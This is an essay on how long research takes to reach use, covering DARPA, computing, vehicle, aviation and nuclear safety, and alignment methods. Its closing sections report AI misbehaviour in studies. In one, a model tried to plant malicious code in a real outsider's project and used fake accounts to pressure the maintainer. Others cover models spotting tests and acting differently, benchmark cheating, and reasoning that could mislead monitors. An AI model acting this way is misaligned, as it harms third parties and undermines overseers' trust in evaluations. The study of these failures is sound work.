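Self-driving vehicles took longer. DARPA funded an autonomous land vehicle in the 1980s, and a German team had a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich by 1987. When DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, none finished, and the best covered less than 8 of the 142 miles. Five finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 several completed a race among other traffic. Google hired some of the leading competitors for its self-driving project. That project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service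 to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 16 years after the first race and 33 years after the Munich demonstration.

### How often DARPA's projects reach use

Richardson and colleagues, working under a DARPA contract, followed 18 programmes that began in or around 1991, whether or not they succeeded, to try to avoid survivorship bias. By 2001, 12 of the 18 (67%) had passed a product to the armed forces. Because every programme was followed for about ten years, this share directly estimates p × G(10), the chance of use within ten years.

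This success rate is far higher than the rough figure of 2.5% for therapies entering animal tests, but the two rates have different start and end points. Richardson and colleagues counted a product as successful if it had been adopted for a major weapon still under development, even if no soldier had used it. Of the 12 successful products, 11 had at least been tested as prototypes in realistic conditions before they left DARPA.

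The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 41% to 87%. Half of the 18 programmes aimed to put nearly finished technology into existing equipment or involved consortia that shared costs with industry. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. The researchers had expected a rate of around 25% and wondered whether 1991 was an unusually good year.

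Five of the six unsuccessful programmes were at the research end of DARPA's work. One of the six was still in progress, so its outcome was not yet known. In another, researchers cut the price of synthetic diamond for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. The armed forces still didn't adopt it, because they would have had to redesign existing systems to fit it.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later tried to measure the success rate across many more programmes. Its report, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), covers 150 programmes completed between 2010 and 2014, but GAO could not give a reliable rate because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently. GAO then studied ten programmes in detail and found that the most important factor in success was military or commercial demand for the technology,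 together with a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme started.

GAO also found that DARPA treated getting its technology into use as a secondary priority. The agency's main aim is radical innovation, so a low success rate wouldn't necessarily mean it was doing badly. GAO recommended regular reviews of each programme's plans for reaching users, more training for managers and wider sharing of technical data, but the Department of Defense declined all three recommendations.

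### The "tire tracks" studies of computing

In 1995 a committee of the US National Research Council charted how computing research had led to large industries. People call the chart "tire tracks" because of its parallel lines for university research, industrial research and products. Brooks and Sutherland (1995), in *Evolving the High Performance Computing and Communications Initiative*, report that a dozen major innovations took 10 to 15 years to go from research to commercial application, and seldom less. (This Brooks is Fred, a computer scientist known for his work on managing software projects.)

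The National Research Council's *Innovation in Information Technology* (2003) repeats the range and adds that 15 years is more common than 10. But it states that every example on its chart took decades to get from first concept to successful market. Serious work on speech recognition, for instance, began in the early 1970s but did not produce a successful product for continuous speech on personal computers until 1997. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless they use different start or end points. For example, one might end at the first product and the other at a large market.

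The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) warns that lags vary widely and are hard to predict, in place of the earlier 10-to-15-year rule. Some ideas also go out of fashion and return. Engineers at computer companies developed virtual machines in the 1960s to let many people share one computer, and academics reinvented them in the 1990s for a different purpose. They later became a foundation of cloud computing. Someone studying virtual machines in 1985 might well have concluded that they had reached use quickly and then become obsolete.

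The charts also show ideas moving in both directions between companies and universities. IBM developed an early relational database, which stores information in linked tables, but didn't sell it at first. Researchers at Berkeley developed the technology further with government funding, and start-ups sold it before IBM and other established companies did. The products then raised new research questions. IBM also conceived RISC, a simpler kind of processor, but it reached the market only after DARPA funded more work at Berkeley and Stanford.

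In cases like these, the "lag from university research" depends on which crossing it is measured from. The charts also can't provide p, because the committees selected ideas that had led to billion-dollar industries. That is a much more demanding end point than first use, so 10 to 15 years probably overestimates the time to a first product. The committees were also arguing for public funding of research, which gave them a reason to emphasize lags too long for private investors.

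### Brooks's time scales

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse stages that take very different lengths of time. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the whole economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment.

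One of Brooks's examples is the operating system Linux, which began in 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Copying software costs almost nothing, so Brooks attributes such delays to people who wait to see how a new technology works for others or don't want to change how they work.

These time scales come from experience and a few examples rather than a sample, and some software has spread much faster. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Brooks could fairly reply that the underlying research took 60 years, and that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one.

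For alignment, the first of Brooks's stages seems more relevant than the second. Debate between AI models was first proposed in 2018, so if it takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, it will get there between 2028 and 2038. But once a developer trains a model with a new technique, everyone who uses that model gets the result without learning about the technique or changing how they work.

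### Whether a mission shortens the lag

Suppose a technology needs 15 years of work by many people before anyone can build it, and then 4 years of development. An agency that starts in year 15 records a lag of 4 years, while a laboratory that works on it from the beginning records 19. The product arrives on the same date in both cases, so the agency's shorter lag doesn't show that it works faster.

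There is a lot of evidence for this kind of selection. Cheney and Van Atta think a programme's success depends partly on sensing when materials and components have advanced far enough to make a new system possible. They note that some DARPA programmes resemble earlier ones that failed, but have better technology available. Other organisations select for readiness more openly. In 2013, GAO reviewed military programmes for moving technology into use and found that most formally check whether a candidate is mature enough. An earlier GAO review found that leading companies keep a technology out of product development until it is mature.

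Even the transistor's short lag was partly due to timing. Wartime radar research had given physicists much purer germanium and silicon, and in 1948 two physicists in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a very similar device. Bell Labs was first, but perhaps by less than a year.

A mission can still make a difference, as the history of the Predator drone shows. In 1978 the engineer Abraham Karem proposed a long-endurance unmanned aircraft to DARPA. A programme manager turned it down, but the agency's director overruled the decision. A version called Amber flew in 1986, two years after its contract. The Navy then took over the programme and gave it low priority, and Karem's company went bankrupt. In the 1990s, when commanders urgently wanted better surveillance in Bosnia, DARPA had a modified version, Predator, ready for users to try within six months. Most of the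 technology already existed, so the main change was that commanders now wanted it.

Selection therefore probably explains much of the short lag from the start of a project, while a committed user shortens the time from a working demonstration to first use. A user can do much less about missing science or components. AT&T, for example, wanted cellular telephony for decades but had to wait for microprocessors. Project Hindsight's median of nine years for directed research could also partly reflect selection, since the military may have directed its scientists towards problems that were ready to solve.

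A researcher with a deadline can choose ideas that are nearly ready. But this doesn't help if the most important problem isn't ready to be solved, and alignment researchers can't simply replace it with an easier one.

### AI companies as integrated laboratories

Like Bell Labs, a frontier AI company does research, builds products and runs them in one organization. Its researchers can work even more closely with the people who use their results. Google, for example, generally places its researchers in product teams, according to the National Academies. An alignment researcher at such a company can test a technique on the model it would be used for, and the person who decides whether to adopt it may be a colleague.

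RLHF, the technique of training a model on human preferences, gives some idea of how quickly alignment research can reach use. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, and in January 2022 OpenAI made language models trained this way the default for its customers. The lag was about five years, as it was for the transistor. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry, as drug companies do, because RLHF made its models more useful.

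AI companies differ most from Bell Labs in having to compete for customers. AT&T had a protected monopoly, so it could pay for research that took decades and expect to keep much of the benefit of any improvement to the telephone system. The National Research Council uses this to explain why dominant companies have funded the most fundamental research, and notes that AT&T cut back its research radically in a process that began with its break-up. If an AI company pays for alignment research that prevents a disaster, its rivals and the public benefit too, so it has less reason to fund slow theoretical work than AT&T did to fund the transistor.

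Managers also may not recognise a good result from a laboratory their own company owns. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built a personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973, but Apple did far more to popularise the design, with the Macintosh in 1984. *Observations*, a summary of the 1995 findings on computing, lists it as a general pattern that a company involved early is not necessarily the one that succeeds commercially.

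Integration also does little to help other companies adopt a method. Bell Labs' licences helped the transistor spread, and an AI company could likewise publish its methods or let its staff take them elsewhere, but it could also keep them secret. Researchers outside the companies are more like the universities on the tire-tracks charts. The National Academies call the training of students the most common form of technology transfer, so the quickest way for an academic's work to reach a frontier model may be through a former student who works on one.

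## Adoption of safety research in cars, aviation and nuclear power

The transistor and the laser made money for the companies that adopted them, but a safety device often costs one group money and protects another. An airline that buys a collision warning system, for example, also protects the passengers on other airlines' planes. A safety technique can therefore work for years before it is widely used.

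It helps to separate four dates for each of these techniques: when it was conceived, when it was first shown to work, when it became legally required, and when most equipment in use had it. The last two can be decades apart.

### Seat belts, airbags and stability control

Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the three-point seat belt in 1958, and Volvo was selling cars with it a year later. American regulators required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968. But in the early 1980s only about one in seven American drivers wore a belt. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and by the early 1990s most Americans did. So for more than 20 years, the main obstacle was that people didn't use the belts they already had.

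The delay led to avoidable deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes American car safety rules, estimated that car safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* attributes more than 330,000 of them to seat belts. These figures come from a statistical model, so they are less exact than they look.

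Airbags took longer to become mandatory. Inventors patented the idea in the early 1950s, and General Motors sold a limited number of cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. Regulators issued a rule in 1970 that would have required automatic protection for people who didn't wear belts, then repeatedly postponed it. The Reagan administration cancelled the rule in 1981, but the Supreme Court decided in 1983 that the administration hadn't properly justified the cancellation. A new rule in 1984 let carmakers choose between airbags and belts that fastened themselves. The government first required driver airbags in September 1996, on some vehicles.

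By 2010, 88% of registered vehicles had a driver airbag as standard or optional equipment, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012). Antilock brakes had also reached 88%, after almost the same time on the market, although NHTSA never required them and early research hadn't shown that they improved safety. Carmakers and buyers evidently wanted them anyway, so widespread adoption doesn't always require a law or proof of benefit.

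Electronic stability control extends antilock braking by braking individual wheels when a car starts to skid. It went on sale in 1995, but researchers couldn't measure its effect on crashes until many cars had it and there were crashes to study. Around 2004, studies in several countries found that it prevented a large share of single-vehicle crashes. In 2007, NHTSA issued a rule requiring it on all new light vehicles from September 2011.

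### Waiting for old cars to disappear

Even a requirement for every new car leaves the old ones on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) gives these figures for the United States:

| Feature | First sold (model year) | On nearly all new vehicles | Share of registered vehicles in 2023 | Predicted to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
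| Stability control | 1995 | 2011, by law | 80% (including vehicles where it was optional) | 2034 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2018, by law | 57% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 2022 target, by voluntary agreement | 28% | 2045 |

Stability control will have taken 39 years to reach 95% of vehicles if the forecast is right. The requirement took full effect after the first 16 years, and the other 23 are mostly the time it takes owners to scrap older cars.

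A stricter law can shorten the time until every new car has a safety feature, but not the time it takes to replace older cars. In 2012 the Highway Loss Data Institute predicted that forward collision warning, then available on about 1% of vehicles, would take until about 2050 to reach 95%. Even if every new car had the feature from 2013, reaching 95% would take until 2034.

These forecasts can be too optimistic. In 2012 the institute expected stability control to reach 95% in 2029, but it now expects this in 2034. One possible reason is that people are keeping their cars longer. The average American passenger vehicle is now 12.8 years old, and the National Safety Council reports that the average has risen by about 10% in ten years.

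Automatic emergency braking spread through new cars without a law requiring it. Twenty carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their new vehicles by the production year starting in September 2022. The feature was standard on 6% of new vehicle lines in 2015 and 78% in 2023. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which helped negotiate the promise, found in *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* that features covered by a law or such a promise were spreading faster than others.

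### Collision avoidance in the air

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Airlines and the American authorities then began work on a device to warn pilots if air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart.

An engineer at the manufacturer Bendix, John Morrell, contributed one of the main ideas, which was to measure danger in time instead of distance:

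**time to closest approach = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing**

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart would meet in 30 seconds if they were closing at 600 knots, and in 3 minutes if they were closing at 100 knots. A warning based on distance alone would come at the same distance in both cases.

By the early 1970s several manufacturers had collision-avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines concluded that the systems would give too many false alarms near busy airports and pilots would stop trusting them. Each system also detected only aircraft carrying the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained little.

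A design first demonstrated in 1974 avoided the second problem by using signals from the transponders that airliners already carried for air traffic control. The design still caused too much radio interference in crowded skies, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role*, a 1989 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment. The FAA increased its efforts after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego in 1978. In 1981 it chose an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

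The FAA's history of the system describes how Piedmont Airlines tested it on passenger flights. In 1982 the airline flew about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers checked whether the warnings made sense. In 1987 it flew about 1,200 more hours and let the pilots follow the instructions.

Between those trials, in 1986, an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California. The FAA proposed a requirement in August 1987, and Congress passed one that December. The original deadline for large airliners was the end of 1991, but Congress later extended it to the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision and 19 years after the 1974 demonstration.

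A newer case, a receiver called ADS-B In, is following a similar course. It shows pilots the traffic around them, using positions that other aircraft broadcast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't make rules, urged the FAA in 2008 to bring it in quickly. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), the board's chair, said the receivers would have alerted the helicopter crew 48 seconds before the collision and the jet's crew 59 seconds before it. The jet's crew had 19.5 seconds' warning, and the helicopter's crew had none.

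The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also attributes the collision to the design of the airspace and poor oversight by the FAA and the Army, so the missing receivers were only part of the problem. The Senate and House passed different bills in response, and *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed on a 2031 deadline. If the bill passes and the deadline holds, the lag from the board's recommendation to use will be 23 years.

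### Ground-proximity warning

Airlines adopted another warning system in about two years. In the early 1970s, crews quite often flew working aircraft into the ground without realising it was there. Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, had come up with a warning device in the late 1960s, according to Honeywell's *Don Bateman’s brainchild still saving lives after 50 years*. The device used a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below.

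On 12 September 1974, the FAA proposed requiring ground proximity warning systems on large turbine-powered airliners. On 1 December, a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain west of Washington, killing all 92 people on board, and the FAA issued the final rule 17 days later. The proposal came before the crash, although the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* calls the crash the impetus for this and other safety improvements. The crash may have affected the timing, since the final rule, FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, shortened the time airlines had to comply and set a deadline of 1 December 1975.

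When the FAA issued the rule, it was still working on a detailed technical standard for the equipment. Airlines asked for more time because of delays in certification and delivery, and the FAA extended the deadline. All the major airlines had complied by the end of 1976, according to Aireform's *This Day in FAA History*.

The rule took much longer to reach smaller aircraft. The FAA extended it to small passenger jets in 1978 but left out small propeller-driven airliners, because most experts thought their pilots could regain height more quickly. Accident investigations later contradicted this, and in 1992 the FAA extended the rule to those with ten or more passenger seats.

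The first devices also gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead, because their sensors pointed straight down. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 with a working device hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. An improved version, available by 1997, compared the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the terrain. Government researchers studied similar accidents from 1985 to 1995 and estimated that it could have prevented 95 to 100% of them. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) required the improved version by March 2005, even on many business aircraft. Business operators objected that their safety record was already excellent.

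### Reactor safety before and after Three Mile Island

In the early 1970s, American nuclear regulators concentrated on one accident, the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The Reactor Safety Study, which the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen directed and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, instead estimated the probability of many sequences of failures. It concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator errors contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large pipe breaks did.

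The method multiplies the probabilities along each sequence of events. Suppose a small leak happens once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, and the emergency pumps fail one time in 100. A leak followed by pump failure then happens once in 100,000 reactor-years. If operators also mistakenly turn the pumps off in one leak out of ten, leaks without working pumps happen roughly once in 10,000 reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors would then have about one such accident a century, compared with one every thousand years from pump failures alone.

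Critics objected that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. An expert review in 1978 reached the same conclusion, but also recommended using the method more. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, causing what amounted to a small leak of cooling water. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Official investigations then recommended much more use of the study's method. In 1988 the commission asked every plant to carry out its own analysis, and most had finished by the mid-1990s. The method therefore took about 20 years to go from the study to widespread use.

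In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote a memo recommending clearer instructions, but the new instructions didn't reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

The utilities did make one change quickly, setting up an institute within nine months of the accident to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. They had a strong motive, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

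Passive cooling has been much slower to spread. In reactors such as Westinghouse's AP1000, gravity and natural circulation keep the core cool for three days after an accident without pumps, outside power or operator action. Westinghouse began work on its passive designs in the 1980s, and regulators approved the first in 1999. But the first AP1000 didn't start up until 2018, in China, and the two in the United States opened in 2023 and 2024. Owners can't practically rebuild the country's more than 90 other power reactors around passive cooling, and they often run a reactor for 60 years.

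After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Congress told the Department of Energy to develop accident-tolerant fuel. Ordinary fuel rods have a zirconium alloy casing. When the casing overheats, it reacts with steam and produces hydrogen, which caused the explosions at Fukushima. A chromium coating slows the reaction. The first test rods went into a commercial American reactor in 2018, but in 2025 utilities were still using coated rods only in small test batches.

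Most of this delay comes from testing, because test rods have to spend several years in a reactor before engineers can examine them and regulators can approve wider use. Slow replacement isn't the cause, since operators replace about a third of a reactor's fuel every 18 to 24 months. The coating may also give operators only a little extra time in a severe accident, so manufacturers promote the new fuel partly as a way to run reactors longer between refuellings.

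### Comparing the causes of delay

| Technique | Concept | Working demonstration | Legal requirement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point seat belt | 1958 | 1959 | 1968 | Most people wore belts by the early 1990s |
| Driver airbag | Early 1950s | Mid-1970s | 1996 | 88% of vehicles in 2010 |
| Stability control | Late 1980s | 1995 | 2011 | 80% of vehicles in 2023 |
| Airliner collision avoidance | After 1956 | 1974 | 1987 | Deadline for all large airliners in 1993 |
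| Ground-proximity warning | Late 1960s | Early 1970s | 1974 | All major airlines by the end of 1976 |
| Reactor risk analysis | Late 1960s | 1975 | 1988 (a formal request) | Most American plants by the mid-1990s |
| Passive reactor cooling | 1980s | 1990s, in test rigs | None | Two American reactors |
| Coated reactor fuel | About 2012 | 2018 | None | Test batches in 2025 |

All but the last two of these techniques eventually became common, so the table can't provide p.

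The aviation cases suggest that, as with COVID-19 vaccines, a disaster speeds up adoption mainly when a solution is nearly ready. The Grand Canyon collision created strong demand for a device that nobody could yet build, and airliners didn't get one for 37 years. When the TWA plane crashed, manufacturers could already supply ground-proximity warning systems, and the airlines had them in about two years. However, the timing is only weak evidence that a crash caused a rule, because fatal crashes were so common in the 1970s that one would have preceded almost any rule.

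Cost matters most when the harm is rare or falls on other people. Large airliners had been in only two midair collisions in American airspace in the 15 years before 1989, so a single airline could reasonably expect never to need the collision avoidance system TCAS. Cost is still an argument against car safety rules. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) notes that critics, including some in Congress, blame advanced safety technology for higher car prices.

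Liability can speed up or slow down the adoption of safety technology. In the 1970s, carmakers worried about lawsuits from people hurt by airbags. Later, people hurt in cars without airbags sued. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked such claims for cars built under the 1984 rule, because the government had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. American law also limits what a nuclear operator has to pay after an accident, which weakens one incentive to prevent accidents.

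### When delay prevented harm

Airbags are the best-known case for adopting safety research slowly. The American standard required them to protect an unbelted adult man in a 30 mph crash, so they inflated with great force. They killed well over 100 children, mostly in the 1990s and often in minor crashes. Many of the children were unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats. If the government had required airbags in the 1970s, when even fewer children wore belts, they might have killed many more.

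But carmakers had warned in the early 1970s that airbags could endanger children, and two decades of delay did not solve the problem. Once the deaths drew attention to it, carmakers introduced weaker airbags within a few years, and later added sensors that adjust or switch off the airbag for a small passenger. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so a long delay also meant many deaths that airbags could have prevented.

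The delay to TCAS was more useful because people spent much of it testing. Pilots would have learned to ignore the systems that were rejected in the early 1970s, and hiding the displays from pilots in 1982 let engineers study false alarms without putting passengers at risk. The FAA's safety studies predicted that even the finished system would cause some near collisions, but that it would cut the total by more than 90%.

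### Which causes apply to AI companies

AI has much the same problem of who pays for safety, because a company that pays to prevent a disaster shares the benefit with its rivals and the public. Developers could make a joint promise, as the carmakers did over automatic braking. Their promise would be harder to verify, because anyone can check whether a car has automatic brakes, but outsiders usually can't see how a company trained its model.

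The need to prove benefit may be an even bigger obstacle for AI than it was for cars. Researchers could compare crashes in cars with and without stability control, but alignment researchers can't measure a reduction in catastrophes that have never happened. Their position is closer to that of the reactor analysts in 1975, who had to estimate the risk of an accident they hadn't seen. Those analysts had records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a highly capable AI system would pursue a harmful aim.

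Liability may encourage a company to prevent ordinary harms, but it gives less incentive to prevent a disaster so large that the damages would exceed what any company could pay.

Slow replacement of equipment caused the longest part of the lag for stability control and nearly all of it for passive cooling. It mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a developer can update a model for all its users at once. Like an airline in 1974, an AI developer has a small number of systems to change.

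AI companies may well wait for a disaster before adopting safety research, as reactor operators did. The operators could learn from Three Mile Island because the damage stayed largely inside the plant. If the first serious AI accident is equally limited, a technique that researchers have already tested could spread within a year or two, as ground-proximity warning did. A technique that still needs years of research would probably not be ready in time, and if the accident is irreversible, companies won't have a chance to apply what they learn from it.

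## How alignment differs from the fields that were measured

An AI developer can update a model for all its users at once, which suggests a shorter lag than in car safety. The lag could also be longer, because developers can't test a system that nobody has built yet. It helps to divide an alignment lag into three stages: from the idea to a working demonstration, from the demonstration to first use in a released model, and from first use to use by every frontier developer.

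| Difference from other fields | What it changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies make most deployment decisions | First use to wide use | Shorter |
| No factory, fleet replacement or multi-year approval | Demonstration to wide use | Shorter |
| Many researchers work where the models are built | Idea to first use | Shorter |
| The most dangerous systems don't exist yet | Idea to demonstration, and p | Longer, and lower p |
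| Models may behave differently under test | Demonstration to first use, and p | Longer, and lower p |
| Researchers lack agreed problems and measures | Idea to first use | Longer |
| Safety may cost speed or revenue | Demonstration to wide use, and p | Longer, and lower p |
| Model designs change | p | Lower, especially for slow results |
| AI progress sets a deadline | The value of a late result | Lower, with the same lag |

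### Fewer people to persuade

Doctors took more than half of Balas and Boren's 17 years to change their practice. Alignment researchers have far fewer people to persuade. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared eight recent models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, and all eight came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Having few developers helps a technique reach first use more than it helps it reach wide use. Suppose five developers decide independently, and each has an 80% chance of adopting a technique within two years. At least one will almost certainly adopt it, but the chance that all five will is only about 33%. The chance that all five adopt it matters more if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

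A new training method also needs no factory or years of regulatory approval. But a method that works on a small model may not work on the largest one, and a developer may not want to risk an expensive training run to find out. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can also keep running that model for years after newer ones are released.

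Many alignment researchers work inside AI companies, which should shorten the time from an idea to its first use. Researchers elsewhere depend on what the companies show them. AISI's team had unusually good access, including the models' full written reasoning, but it lacked detailed information about Anthropic's training, so it couldn't establish why that training had failed to prevent one model's misbehaviour.

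### Three methods that reached released models

Dating a few alignment methods gives a rough check on whether these advantages matter.

| Method | First paper | Released model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | Hugging Face's Zephyr, October 2023 | 5 months |

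In constitutional AI, a model revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles, and the developer then trains it partly on an AI's judgements instead of people's. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate model of human preferences that RLHF usually needs.

All three lags are well below Project Hindsight's median of nine years, and two are below six months. However, the three methods were chosen after they had succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate p. The two fastest also built on RLHF. The start dates are also debatable. Anthropic was already developing Claude when it published the constitutional AI paper. Researchers had trained simple software agents with human feedback by 2008, and counting from then gives RLHF a lag of almost 14 years.

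All three methods also had commercial value, because they improved a model's answers or made training cheaper. Other prominent proposals seem not to have reached use. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, proposed in 2016, an AI system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. The idea became well known among alignment researchers, but there is no public sign that anyone has trained a leading language model that way. The same seems to be true of debate, proposed in 2018. Together with RLHF, that makes one success among three prominent proposals from 2016 to 2018. Three cases are far too few for an estimate, but they probably reflect the field better than the table does.

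### Systems that don't exist yet

Engineers could test an airbag by crashing a real car. Alignment researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can study, so a demonstration on today's models is in some ways closer to an animal study than to a human trial. Only 5% of the older therapies in Ineichen's data went from animal studies to approval. That comparison may be too harsh, since developers usually build a new model much like the last one, so results may carry over better between models than from animals to people.

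But the effects of training can fail to carry over even within a single model. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues later edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, then resumed the task in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

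Anyone who had tested the model only with direct questions could have concluded that its training had worked. If training can fail to carry over from a question to a long task, a method that works on this year's models may also fail on much more capable ones. That possibility lowers p. But AISI found the problem without a superhuman system, and researchers can start working on it now. How much they lose by waiting for more capable systems depends on how many of the important failures show up early.

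### Models that can recognise a test

A drug can't detect that it is being tested and perform better as a result, but some machines can. In 2015 regulators learned that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight AI models 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. If better training caused the drop, alignment work had an effect very quickly. But AI models can also learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

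But the newer Anthropic models' written reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI first published these findings in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations could be partly right.

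A low score can also mean that a model isn't capable enough to misbehave successfully. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Its successors did try, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra's result is hard to interpret because its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and a model might behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

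Models seem to be getting better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use. The models had to judge which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. Because asking the question prompts a model to look for tests, Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

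Recognising a test need not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a right one.

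Another result points the other way. The forum writer peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that the line cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely affected the previous version, whose cheating went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

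So tests can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A cautious developer may need extra months to check whether a technique works, which lengthens the lag. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A less cautious developer may adopt a technique that improves behaviour only in tests. In a study of lags, that would count as research reaching use, but it would do little for safety.

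Measuring behaviour in real use, as the Volkswagen researchers did, would help, but developers' monitoring systems can miss things too. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. In one case, it reasoned that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants was a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that arguments like these could lead a monitor to treat an attack as acceptable.

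### No agreed measure of success

After 1948, engineers could judge any error-correcting code by how close it came to Shannon's limit. Alignment researchers have no comparable target, and they disagree about which problems matter most. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) described tests for misalignment as "still nascent". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) said that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it, then listed the company's methods and where each one falls short.

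Even a narrow question can lack a standard measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers use different metrics to report whether models recognise tests, with some based on what a model represents internally and others on what it writes or does. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, could lower a score by up to 0.08. That is more than the 0.05 difference in score between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested.

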